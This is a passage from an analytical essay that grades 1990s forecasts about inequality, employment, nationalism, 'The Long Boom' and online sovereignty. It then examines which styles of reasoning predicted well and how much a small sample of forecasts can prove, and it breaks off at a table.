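The other half of the forecast, "more unequal within jurisdictions," did less well: it was right for some large countries and wrong for many others. Inequality has risen in India, where Thomas Piketty and colleagues estimate that the top 1% received 22.6% of income in 2022–23, the highest share in a century of records. It also rose in China until about 2008. In Britain it has changed little since the early 1990s. In Brazil, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one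 person has it all), fell from about 0.60 in 1997 to about 0.52.

Even in the United States, economists disagree about how much inequality has risen. Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1%'s share of income before tax rose from about 10% in 1980 to about 19% in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter put the 2019 figure at about 14%. They find that the top 1%'s share after taxes and benefits has hardly changed since the 1960s.

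Much of the dispute is about income that never appears on a tax return. Piketty and his colleagues assume that business owners who report high incomes also hide a lot. Auten and Splinter use the results of tax audits, which suggest that more of the hidden income belongs to people further down the income distribution. Their critics reply that ordinary audits miss the sophisticated evasion that only the rich can afford. Both sides find that the top share of pre-tax income has risen since 1980, which is enough to score the direction of the forecast, but the size of the rise remains in doubt.

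Frank and Cook wrote about pay, where the evidence is clearer. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, estimates that the top 1% of American earners received about 7% of all wages in 1979 and about 12% in 2023. Music followed their theory closely. The economist Alan Krueger found that the top 1% of performers took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 60% in 2017. Frank and Cook's forecast scores 2.

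A forecast that extended the existing trend would have scored as well. The top 1% had already taken more than 40% of the growth in American earnings over the previous two decades, according to Penguin Random House's description of *The Winner Take All Society*. Krugman's 1996 figures, reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Share The Wealth!*, show that the top 5% of families had 12 times the average income of the bottom 20% in 1970 and more than 19 times in 1994. Alan Greenspan, who ran the US central bank, told Congress in July 1995 that growing inequality could become a "major threat to our society", according to The New York Review of Books.

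### Why inequality rose

Frank and Cook's explanation is harder to assess than their forecast. Television is a good test because it reached some American cities years before others. The economist Felix Koenig found that when a local station opened, the best-paid entertainers earned much more and those below them lost income and work. Technology can therefore have the effect Frank and Cook described. In *Winner-Take-All Markets* (2013), they restated their argument that talent is distributed much as it always was, but the most talented now have more opportunities to use it.

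But entertainers are a small part of the top 1%. Jon Bakija, Adam Cole and Bradley Heim found that managers and people in finance accounted for about 70% of the increase in the income share of the top 0.1% between 1979 and 2005. A chief executive's pay depends on a board of directors as well as the market. Krugman argued in 1996 that values had changed more than technology or trade, and that companies had come to accept pay gaps they would once have avoided. France and Japan have the same computers but saw much smaller increases at the top. Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva found that top income shares rose most in countries that cut their top tax rates most. Competition between governments for mobile companies and people may have encouraged some of those cuts.

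Further down the income scale, technology seems to matter more. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to automation of tasks that particular groups of workers used to do. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld attribute a third of the growth in wage inequality among men, and a fifth among women, to the decline of unions. These estimates can't be added together, because they measure different things and the causes interact. For example, a company that can buy robots or move production to China has more power when it bargains with a union.

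Trade affected some places much more than others. By one well-known estimate, competition from Chinese imports eliminated about two million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, many of them in towns that depended on furniture or textiles. The growth that reduced inequality between countries therefore increased some inequality within them, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected. But they thought information would cross borders more easily than goods, and most of the damage came from trade in goods. Their forecast gets 1 because half of it was right and the other half was mixed.

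### Jobs and pay

Rifkin's forecast scores 0 because employment has not collapsed. A forecast of no change would have scored higher. About 72% of people aged 15 to 64 in OECD countries had a job in 2025, the highest share on record and up from about 65% in the late 1990s. In the United States, about 81% of people aged 25 to 54 were working in 2025, the same as in 1997.

The forecast of an underclass is a little more plausible for American men alone. The share of men aged 25 to 54 with jobs fell from about 88% in 1997 to 86% in 2025, continuing a decline that began in the 1950s. That is a real problem, but it is far from the 24% in the dice example.

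Steady jobs have also remained common. The typical American worker had been with the same employer for 3.8 years in 1996 and 3.9 years in 2024. Independent contractors made up 6.7% of workers in 1995 and 7.4% in 2023. In 2016 Krueger and Lawrence Katz reported a large rise in contract, temporary and freelance work over ten years, but in 2019 they concluded that the true increase was probably only one or two percentage points.

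In *The end of the Long Boom*, Dunn (2022) writes that almost one in six British workers now works for an online platform at least once a week. Most must do it on the side, since only about 13% of British workers are self-employed, much the same as in 1997. He also points out that smartphones let companies monitor workers cheaply and pay them only by the task. Davidson and Rees-Mogg foresaw that technology, but not that large companies such as Uber would own it. Computers made it cheaper to manage employees as well as to hire contractors, so Coase's theory did not imply that companies would shrink. The forecast gets 0.

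Krugman's forecast is harder to score because his story is set in 2096, but he gave dates for some of it. He wrote that vast numbers of routine office jobs began to disappear in the mid-1990s, and that the time of "ever-rising wage premia" for the educated was already over. Office and administrative jobs fell from about 14% of American employment in the early 2000s to about 10% twenty years later. The extra pay that comes with a degree stopped growing around 2000, a few years later than he said. In 2024 the typical full-time worker with a bachelor's degree still earned 66% more than one who had only finished high school.

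| Occupation in the United States | Median pay, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Software developers | $133,080 |
| Registered nurses | $93,600 |
| Plumbers | $62,970 |
| Electricians | $62,350 |
| All occupations | $49,500 |

Plumbers and electricians earn more than most workers, though less than half as much as software developers. Managers and professionals have also become a larger share of the workforce. Krugman gets a score of 1 because he was right about clerks but, so far, wrong about graduates.

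In a later article, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he said that something resembling artificial intelligence had advanced more than he expected, and that his point about mental and manual work "seems to stand". In his 1996 essay, he had assumed that the AI movement "went from defeat to defeat". If AI now replaces graduates, his forecast will come true partly because that assumption was wrong.

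### The nationalist reaction

Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that the losers in rich countries would turn against free trade, foreign ownership and immigration, especially immigration by groups who looked different. They would also hate the rich and the well-educated. The reaction would be strongest among people of "middling skills" who had expected better, and weaker among the very poor. It would include attacks on computers and their users, like the attacks by the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

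The first part looks accurate today. Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016, and Donald Trump won that year's US presidential election by promising to restrict trade and immigration. In 2025 he raised average American tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s. Alternative for Germany, a nationalist party founded in 2013, came second in the 2025 German election with 20.8% of the vote. In 2016 Trump won most white voters without college degrees but lost among voters with household incomes below $50,000, which roughly matches the book's prediction about the middle and the poor.

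Support for nationalist parties was growing in France and Austria in the 1990s, but extending that trend would hardly have led anyone to predict a nationalist American president. A forecast of "no change" would have been even less accurate. Davidson and Rees-Mogg therefore deserve more credit for their forecast about nationalism than for the one about inequality.

The book's theory of the nationalist reaction deserves less credit than its forecast of one. The left-wing philosopher Richard Rorty predicted in 1998 that workers who felt abandoned would turn to a strongman, without assuming that the state would run out of money. Several studies have found that voters moved towards nationalists where Chinese imports or industrial robots had eliminated jobs, so economic loss was part of the cause. It can't be the whole cause, because Poland elected a nationalist government in 2015 after two decades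 of rapid growth, and India has had one since 2014. The book expected the reaction to be milder in fast-growing countries like these.

The predicted attack on technology mostly did not happen. People set fire to some British phone masts in 2020 because of a false rumour that 5G caused covid, but nationalist voters use smartphones, and nationalist politicians have depended heavily on social media. Some of the technology elite joined the nationalists. Peter Thiel, the book's best-known admirer, gave $15 million to support J. D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, although Davidson and Rees-Mogg had expected nationalists to target people like him. The forecast gets 1, though its political half alone would get 2.

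### The Long Boom

Growth of 4% to 6% a year for twenty years would have made an economy between 2.2 and 3.2 times as large. The American economy was only about one and a half times as large in 2019 as in 1999. The world economy came closer, growing a little under 4% a year when adjusted for price differences between countries, and about 3% without that adjustment. Extending the previous few decades of world growth would have given a better forecast than Schwartz and Leyden's.

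Prosperity did spread in Asia. About four in ten of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, and about one in ten do now. In the United States, the typical household's income was lower in 2014 than in 1999, after inflation. Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom* quotes the forecast that tax receipts would swell by about 2000 and solve the American deficit. The government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001 but has run deficits ever since. Schwartz and Leyden also expected "a spirit of generosity" towards those left behind, an American welcome for immigrants and a stable Russian economy by about 2005.

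Like the science fiction writers in Arb's study, they forecast technology better than its effects. They expected video calls to catch on around 2005, and Dunn notes that Intel built a chip with a billion transistors about five years earlier than they had forecast. He attributes the long rise in share prices after 2009 more to central banks, which made borrowing very cheap, than to any gain in productivity.

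Leyden disagrees. In a 2022 essay that Karpf quotes, he wrote that the broad story "pretty much played out by 2020". He cited the billions of people who had come online, China's new wealth and the Dow Jones share index's rise from 5,000 to 30,000. China's growth is a good point, but share prices are a poor measure of general prosperity because the richest tenth of Americans hold roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares. "The Long Boom" gets a score of 1. Open markets did help Asia, but in 1997 China had few computers and its growth depended mainly on factories.

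| Forecast | Counted | Mark | Direction | Size | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and Cook: pay concentrates at the top | Yes | 2 | Right | None given | None given | Partly right |
| Rifkin: machines outpace new jobs | Yes | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Wrong |
| Schwartz and Leyden: shared prosperity | Yes | 1 | Right | Too large | Partly right | Partly right |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: unequal within countries, equal between them | Yes | 1 | Partly right | Too large | None given | Partly right |
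| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: piecework replaces jobs | Yes | 0 | Partly right | Too large | None given | Wrong |
| Davidson and Rees-Mogg: nationalism and attacks on technology | Yes | 1 | Partly right | None given | Roughly right | Partly right |
| Krugman: demand moves from office to manual work | No | 1 | Partly right | Too large | Too early | Partly right |

### The ten spoilers

Beside the article, Wired printed a list of ten things that could cut the boom short. People share it online every year or so, usually as proof of uncanny foresight. *DopeZine vol. 1*, a collection of essays by members of an internet forum, concluded in 2022 that "the sidebar had the better of the argument". Karpf writes that basically all ten happened, and Leyden himself says all ten appeared "in some form".

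Both are too generous. Strictly, the list can't be graded, because it covers only what "could" happen. The marks below show whether each event happened as described.

| Spoiler | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A new cold war between China and the United States | A trade war from 2018 and limits on chip sales from 2022 | 2 |
| New technology fails to raise productivity | American productivity grew quickly until about 2004, then slowly | 1 |
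| Russia becomes a kleptocracy or threatens Europe | It invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022 | 2 |
| European integration stops | Britain left, but the EU grew from 15 members to 27 | 0 |
| Climate change disrupts the food supply | The climate warmed and food prices jumped several times, mostly for other reasons | 1 |
| Crime and terrorism make the world pull back | The attacks of September 2001 led to wars and tighter borders, but trade kept growing | 1 |
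| Pollution causes a surge in cancer | The American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991 | 0 |
| Energy prices soar and alternatives fail | Oil reached a record price in 2008, but solar power became cheap | 1 |
| A plague kills 200 million people or more | Covid killed about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 | 1 |
| A social backlash stops progress | Nationalists won elections, but technology kept advancing | 1 |

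Two of the ten happened as described, six happened in part or on a smaller scale, and two did not happen. Some were likely from the start. For example, three influenza pandemics had struck in the eighty years before 1997. At that rate, the chance of another within twenty-five years was about 60%, although none since 1918 had killed close to 200 million people.

Karpf is more persuasive about how Schwartz and Leyden used the list. In an article of about 11,000 words, they hardly mention the spoilers, how likely they were or how anyone might prevent them. He calls this kind of scenario a disguised prediction, because its authors can take credit if it comes true and say it was only one possibility if it doesn't. Schwartz still believed in the long boom in 2022, according to Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022). In a 2022 essay, Leyden forecast another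 boom for 2025 to 2050, with ten new spoilers. He also judged that American politics had turned decisively towards progressives, but Trump won the presidency again in 2024.

Even rough probabilities would have changed the original article. If each of the ten spoilers had only a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Schwartz and Leyden's boom would then have been more likely than not to run into at least one of the things they thought could end it.

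## Which ways of reasoning did well

Of the twenty-four forecasts, seven were right, nine were partly right and eight were wrong, a hit rate of 29%. Three of the seven correct forecasts were about surveillance, two about sovereignty, one about taxation and one about inequality. None of the nine forecasts from *The Sovereign Individual* was right, while seven of the fifteen by other people were. But we have to compare the arguments as well as the authors to learn anything useful for later forecasts.

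### Sorting the arguments

Each forecaster started from something they knew in the 1990s and reasoned to a claim about the future. This section sorts the forecasts by the step in that reasoning whose removal would leave the claim with the least support. Only the forecaster's own argument counts as evidence of what that step was. If two steps seem equally important, the forecast is sorted by the one the forecaster argued for at greater length.

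Someone who knows Goldsmith was right may credit him with the better kind of argument. It would be safer to remove the names and marks and have someone who did not know the outcomes sort the arguments by the written rule. The forecasts below already had their marks before anyone sorted them, so the next best check is to change the placements a critic could most easily dispute and see how the results change.

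| Main step in the argument | Forecast | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical possibility | Barlow: no enforcement online | 0 |
| Technical possibility | Davidson and Rees-Mogg: mobile high earners escape tax | 0 |
| Technical possibility | Davidson and Rees-Mogg: private money displaces national currencies | 0 |
| Technical possibility | Davidson and Rees-Mogg: private dealings out of reach | 0 |
| Technical possibility | Davidson and Rees-Mogg: piecework replaces jobs | 0 |
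| Technical possibility | Rifkin: machines outpace new jobs | 0 |
| Technical possibility | May: untraceable communication and trade | 1 |
| Technical possibility | Hughes: encryption brings anonymous payments | 1 |
| Technical possibility | Friedman: electronic cash shrinks government | 1 |
| Technical possibility | Schwartz and Leyden: shared prosperity | 1 |
| A mobile few stand for everyone | Davidson and Rees-Mogg: welfare states collapse | 0 |
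| A mobile few stand for everyone | Davidson and Rees-Mogg: competition for residents | 1 |
| A mobile few stand for everyone | Davidson and Rees-Mogg: unequal within countries, equal between them | 1 |
| The state does not respond | Wriston: less freedom of action | 1 |
| The state does not respond | The Economist: tax burden moves to what cannot leave | 1 |
| Intermediaries | Goldsmith: control through local people and companies | 2 |
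| Intermediaries | Baker: the threat is what people reveal | 2 |
| Measured trend | Brin: cheap, universal surveillance | 2 |
| Measured trend | Frank and Cook: pay concentrates at the top | 2 |
| Historical parallel | Davidson and Rees-Mogg: very large states fail | 0 |
| Historical parallel | Davidson and Rees-Mogg: nationalism and attacks on technology | 1 |
| Historical parallel | Keohane and Nye: states still structure politics | 2 |
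| A fork and what decides it | Lessig: a network that is easier to control | 2 |
| None of these | OECD: existing principles work for online trade | 2 |

The OECD forecast fits none of the seven patterns. It was partly a promise, because the ministers who made it belonged to governments that would write the tax laws.

None of the fifteen forecasts in the first three groups was right, while seven of the other nine were. Such a clean split is suspicious. The easiest placements to dispute are those of Brin's forecast and Frank and Cook's, because they also started from what a technology allows. Brin started from cheap cameras, and Frank and Cook from recordings that can reach the whole world. Both forecasts are under trends because cameras were already multiplying and top pay was already rising faster than other pay. If both moved to the first group, two of its twelve forecasts would be right,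 compared with five of the remaining twelve, a smaller difference in the same direction.

### From technical possibility to political result

One argument is that a technology will let people do something, so they will do it, and governments or employers will lose control. Of the ten forecasts that depend mainly on this reasoning, four scored 1 and six scored 0. Davidson and Rees-Mogg took the argument to an extreme, writing that governments would have "no more dominion" over cyberspace than over the seabed or the outer planets. Their forecast that encryption would put private dealings out of governments' reach failed because banks, shops and phone companies took part in those dealings and kept records.

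May made the best use of the argument, although he scored only 1. Governments did fail to stop untraceable communication. Two people who want to keep a message secret need little help from anyone else once they have the software. Untraceable trade also needs someone to deliver the goods and someone to exchange the money, and the police can find either of them. Even for messages, most people got their encryption from large companies such as WhatsApp, which May had not expected.

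Forecasters made a similar mistake about the workplace, where they noticed one use of the computer and missed another that worked against it. Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought computers would make outside contractors so easy to manage that companies would break up. Luu found related mistakes by the futurists Alvin Toffler, who predicted in 1970 that loose "adhocracies" would replace bureaucracies between 1995 and 2020, and Patrick Dixon, who predicted in 1998 that firms with 20 or fewer employees would create most new wealth. Luu replies to Toffler that technology has also let employers monitor their staff more closely.

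### What a mobile few can do

A forecaster may assume that because some people can move their work or money abroad, everyone else will follow. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected people to escape politics "First in scores, then in hundreds, and ultimately in the millions". They did not explain why a nurse or a bus driver would be among the millions. The three forecasts that depend on this assumption got two 1s and a 0.

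The worst prediction was the collapse of the welfare state. The book predicted that taxing capacity would fall by 50 to 70%. The idea was not absurd, because in 2022 the top 1% of American earners paid about 40% of federal income tax, which brought in roughly half of federal revenue. If all of them had left and stopped paying, the government would have lost about a fifth of its revenue. That would have been a serious crisis, but still much smaller than the book predicted, and very few of them left.

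The forecast about incomes did better, but mostly because of factories in China and not because professionals in poor countries sold their work abroad.

A few people or firms that can move may matter a great deal if they account for most of what the forecast is about. Multinationals are a small fraction of all companies, but they make so much of the world's profit that their use of tax havens cost governments nearly a tenth of their corporate tax revenue. A forecaster therefore needs to know both who can move and how much of the total they account for.

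### A state that does not respond

Hardly any forecasters wrote that governments would do nothing. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected a ruthless reaction but dismissed it, writing that "wedding the IRS with the CIA will avail them little". The mistake was to assume that governments would never have methods beyond their existing ones. Most of the forecasts about technical possibility also relied on this assumption, but those by Wriston and The Economist, which both scored 1, relied on it most.

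Wriston's best case was Britain, which let money cross its borders freely and could not hold its exchange rate, and his worst was China, which restricted the movement of money. The Economist was right about tax rates on companies that could relocate but overlooked the tax reliefs that governments could remove.

Governments often responded late. Most Swiss banks did not have to report foreign customers until the 2010s, and the European Union did not make online marketplaces responsible for value added tax on foreign merchants' goods until 2021. A forecast that ignores the state's response can therefore look right for ten or fifteen years. Someone who scored the tax forecasts in 2005 would have rated them much higher.

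### Which companies a state can press

Goldsmith asked who has to cooperate for an online activity to work, and whether a government could reach any of them. He scored 2. His best example was online gambling, because foreign casinos needed American banks to take payments from their customers. Baker also scored 2, though he fits this group only loosely. He traced private information to the bank that held it, but he worried more about business rivals and divorce lawyers than about the police.

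Neither forecast in this group failed, so the worst case for this way of reasoning comes from outside the table. FBI director Louis Freeh also planned to work through intermediaries, and thought that companies could hold spare encryption keys for the police. But software companies were losing foreign sales, and they helped defeat the plan. A forecaster has to consider what a company would lose by obeying as well as what the government could do to it. Gambling companies that defied the United States risked prosecution and the loss of their payments, while software companies could lose customers by accepting Freeh's plan.

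### Extending a measured trend

Brin predicted that something already growing would keep growing, as did Frank and Cook, and both forecasts scored 2. Frank and Cook had the better case because they could explain the trend. Brin was right that cameras would spread but wrong that street crime would nearly vanish as a result.

Forecasts that extend a trend can fail because the trend stops, as the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries did around the 1990s. Luu says Toffler tended to pick trends that were about to end.

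In other cases the trend continues but the forecaster draws the wrong conclusion from it. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he concluded that people would have many of them at home by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Ray Kurzweil's mistake, according to Luu, was to round his data up. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when it was rising by about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year.

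### Historical parallels

The three forecasts in this group scored 0, 1 and 2. Davidson and Rees-Mogg based the one that scored 0 on the Church at the end of the fifteenth century. They argued that the Church had become extremely expensive and that people despised the clergy, much as people in the 1990s despised politicians. Gunpowder then changed who could use force effectively, and the Church shrank. They thought microprocessors would do the same to the state. They also compared the state to conglomerates such as AT&T and ITT that had split into several firms.

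High cost and public contempt are weak grounds for comparing the modern state to the sixteenth-century Church, because people complain about the cost of most governments and few governments collapse. The comparison also lacked a convincing successor to the state. In the sixteenth century, kings and princes were ready to take over much of the Church's land and authority. Davidson and Rees-Mogg suggested small jurisdictions and criminal gangs as the state's successors, but neither could pay for pensions or defend a continent.

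Keohane and Nye, who scored 2, started from earlier forecasts of the state's decline that had failed. They asked how often forecasts of this kind come true, which is a better question than which past event the present resembles.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg compared angry workers with the Luddites. They were right that people who lost out would turn to nationalism, but wrong about attacks on computers, the prediction they took most directly from the comparison.

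### Forks

A forecaster can also describe two ways a technology could develop and explain what will determine which one happens. Lessig saw that the internet could stay a network where nobody checks who you are or become one where everybody does. He thought commerce would lead to checking, and he scored 2.

A fork, meaning a forecast that gives two or more possible outcomes, can't be wrong if the author doesn't say what decides between them. Brin's question about who would look through the cameras got no mark for that reason. The worst case is "The Long Boom", which listed ten things that could end the boom without saying how likely any of them was. The journalist Steven Levy did much better in 1994, when he pointed out that electronic money would be traceable unless somebody designed it not to be. Most electronic payments have turned out to be traceable.

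Thinking about several futures does not in itself improve a forecast. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on expert forecasters, Tetlock gave some experts alternative scenarios to consider before they made their predictions. Those who usually considered many views did worse than before because they gave too much weight to unlikely events. Experts committed to one theory dismissed the scenarios and did no better than before.

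### One theory or many

The same research is the best test of whether the way people reason affects how often they are right. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes how some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions, such as whether inflation would rise and which party would win an election. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same.

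Political ideology, qualifications and access to secret information made no real difference to accuracy. Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs and foxes, names he borrowed from an ancient Greek poet. Hedgehogs used one theory for everything and often called events "certain" or "impossible". Foxes drew on several theories, looked for information in many places and talked about probabilities. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives their results on a scale where the average expert gets 0 and higher is better.

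| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.070 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case | 0.035 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Applying recent frequencies of change | −0.025 to −0.045 |

One form of extrapolation in the table, extending the recent history of the particular case, did better than the foxes. The other, assuming that changes would remain as frequent as they had recently been, did no better than the hedgehogs. The second result fits the number of states, which rose quickly between 1989 and 1994 and then almost stopped rising.

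Hedgehogs did worse inside their own field than outside it, and those with extreme political views did worst. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that when an outcome surprised hedgehogs, they changed their minds by only 19% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 59% for foxes.

Davidson and Rees-Mogg resemble Tetlock's hedgehogs. They applied a single theory, that computers were making large-scale force less profitable, to taxes, borders, money, crime and even the morals of politicians. In the opening chapter, for example, they deduced that crime would rise, but reported violent crime in the United States has fallen a great deal.

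Hedgehogs have correctly predicted some events that nobody else did. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock 2007) mentions the civil war in Yugoslavia and the collapse of the internet bubble. But hedgehogs also made many equally bold predictions that failed, such as a global depression. Davidson and Rees-Mogg's description of cryptographic money, twelve years before bitcoin, looks like another of the successes.

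Tetlock used a questionnaire to find out how his experts thought. Nobody gave one to the 1990s authors, and it's easy to call a writer a hedgehog, someone who reasons from one big idea, once he has been wrong. Frank and Cook also had one big idea, but they used it mainly to explain pay, and they were right.

### Whether knowledge of the subject helps

Most of those 28,000 predictions were for five years ahead or less, a much shorter period than in most of the 1990s forecasts. Tetlock also asked a few people to look further ahead, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Both groups estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The 1997 group also estimated whose borders would change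 through secession, war or negotiation. They spent about a minute on each country.

The results below are Brier scores, so lower is better. The specialists were people who had worked on the subject in question.

| Subject | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, and not simply because they predicted it more often. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders. This may be because a bomb requires materials, equipment and years of work that a specialist can follow, while borders depend more on wars and votes. If so, the specialists' advantage resembles Goldsmith's, since he also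 asked what an activity required.

The 1997 group, who answered in the year that *The Sovereign Individual* came out, expected somewhat too few border changes, the opposite of the book's mistake. Nine of the 40 possible changes on their list happened within 25 years, all in places that already had serious disputes, such as Sudan and Ukraine.

Tetlock and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because they deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Still, both specialists and non-specialists beat a rule based on the actual frequency of border changes but not their locations. People can predict some things in world politics 25 years ahead, at least when the question is narrow.

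Luu makes a stronger case that knowing the subject matters. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that Dixon, the most accurate of those he could score, was right 10% of the time, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. They tended to apply one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood. Kaku's idea was quantum physics, and he expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 partly because he did not consider them "quantum" enough.

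Luu had to look elsewhere to find anyone who had done well. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s impressed Luu most. In them, Bill Gates and others foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. These people knew their subject in detail, had far more data than outsiders and criticised their own mistakes.

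Luu admits that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered the lucky ones. Knowledge alone was not enough to forecast well. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had information as good as Gates's, but said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his settled bets by betting against people who made wild predictions. Luu points out that this method can't predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Keohane and Nye and the OECD ministers scored well partly because they too predicted little change.

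In the twenty-four forecasts, the author's area of expertise mattered. May and Hughes understood encryption very well, but they were also forecasting commerce and government. Three of the seven successful forecasts came from Goldsmith, Baker and Lessig, lawyers who knew how governments get companies to obey. But David Johnson and David Post were also legal scholars, and their forecast that states could not control traffic at the border failed. Wriston, who had run one of the world's largest banks, and Friedman, one of the most famous economists then alive, both wrote about money, and each scored only 1.

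### Good on the technology, poor on its politics?

One possible explanation for these results is that the forecasters understood the technology but misjudged its politics, and several forecasts fit this. Hughes was right about encryption but wrong about anonymous payment. Friedman foresaw electronic cash, but it did not shrink the government. Private digital money exists but has not displaced the dollar.

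Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s, several authors forecast what weapons and other equipment armies would have by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, judged these forecasts quite accurate overall. But weapons take so long to develop that some of the equipment armies had in 2020 was probably already in development when the authors wrote.

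Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 100 forecasts for the year 2000 are a harder test. Richard Albright's eight judges independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better (Muehlhauser 2017). The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, while the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

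All 100 forecasts were about technology, and more than half failed. Kahn and Wiener did well only on computers and communication. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright's own account, suggests that computing may have been easier to predict because of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. If so, Kahn and Wiener's success came from a steady trend and is weak evidence of how well people forecast technology in general. Muehlhauser adds that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so it is hard to tell which forecasts seemed obvious at the time.

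Several of the twenty-four forecasts also count against the explanation. Goldsmith, Keohane and Nye, Lessig and the OECD ministers all forecast politics and scored 2. Davidson and Rees-Mogg were right about the politics of nationalism but wrong about the attacks on technology. May and Friedman got the technology partly wrong, because usable electronic cash arrived much later than they expected.

The forecast that high earners would escape tax failed partly because of a misunderstanding about encryption, which does not stop the payer from reporting a payment. Politics had little to do with the failure of Rifkin's forecast or the one about piecework. New jobs appeared as old ones disappeared, and companies used computers to manage their employees instead of replacing them with contractors.

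The failed forecasts have more in common if "politics" includes everyone who might react to a new technology, such as banks, employers, customers and voters. Barlow overlooked internet providers, and Davidson and Rees-Mogg overlooked the employers and banks that report income to the tax office. Lessig, by contrast, started with the shopkeeper who wants to know who is paying, and reasoned from there to the government.

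## How much the record can prove

The 29% hit rate and the poor record of arguments from technical possibility both come from a small, hand-picked set of forecasts about one technology, which limits how much we can trust either result.

### Confidence without numbers

A hit rate doesn't show how well calibrated the forecasters were, because they gave no probabilities. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy points out that a forecaster who is right half the time is overconfident if she was 90% confident, but well calibrated if she was 50% confident.

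A forecast's wording gives some clue to the forecaster's confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review of 20 studies in which people broadly agreed on what most probability words mean, except "possible". The median reader takes "likely" as 70% and "almost certain" as 95%, according to *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022). "Inevitably" is presumably near the top of the scale. "Not inevitable" gives very little information, since *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) puts it at about 46%.

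"Will" is harder to interpret, because it can express certainty but is also the ordinary way to talk about the future. If all the forecasters meant 95%, about 23 of the 24 forecasts should have come true. Only seven did, or 16 if the nine that were partly right count as full successes. So the forecasters were overconfident if they meant "will" to express near certainty. But prominent forecasts tend to be bold, and the same writers may have been more careful elsewhere.

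A reasonable forecaster can also get many things wrong at once. None of the nine forecasts from *The Sovereign Individual* was right. If Davidson and Rees-Mogg had given each a 70% chance and the nine were independent, the probability of that result would be 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. If all nine instead depended on a single theory they thought 70% likely to be true, the probability would be 30%.

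Comparing an author's firm claims with his hedged ones is more informative. Timothy May was firm about encrypted messages and cautious about digital money, and his forecast failed on the money. Davidson and Rees-Mogg hedged about whether the online economy would outgrow China, but stated flatly that it would have no taxes. A grader could sort every claim in a book by how firmly it is worded and check whether claims with "inevitably" came true more often than claims with "probably".

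Some forecasters did give numerical probabilities in the 1990s. Those whom Tetlock and colleagues questioned in 1997 about changes to borders were well calibrated. The probabilities they stated typically differed by four or five percentage points from how often the events happened. But someone who gave every border the average rate of change as its probability would also be well calibrated, even though those forecasts would not distinguish Ukraine's borders from Latvia's.

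### Twenty-four forecasts, or about ten

If the twenty-four forecasts were a random sample and independent of one another, a hit rate of 50% would have a margin of error of 20 percentage points. The forecasts are not independent, because nine come from one book and rest on much the same theory.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such links increase the variance of an average. Let r be the correlation between marks from the same author. It is 0 if one mark tells you nothing about another, and 1 if they are always the same. Each of the nine forecasts has eight companions from the same book, which makes 9 × 8 = 72 links. Dividing by the 24 forecasts gives 3, so the design effect is

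1 + 3r

The general formula for groups of unequal size in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same answer. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, and the 24 forecasts carry as much information as 24 ÷ 2.5 = 9.6 independent ones. The margin of error for a hit rate of 50% is then 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 9.6), or about 32 percentage points.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Independent forecasts | Margin at a 50% hit rate |
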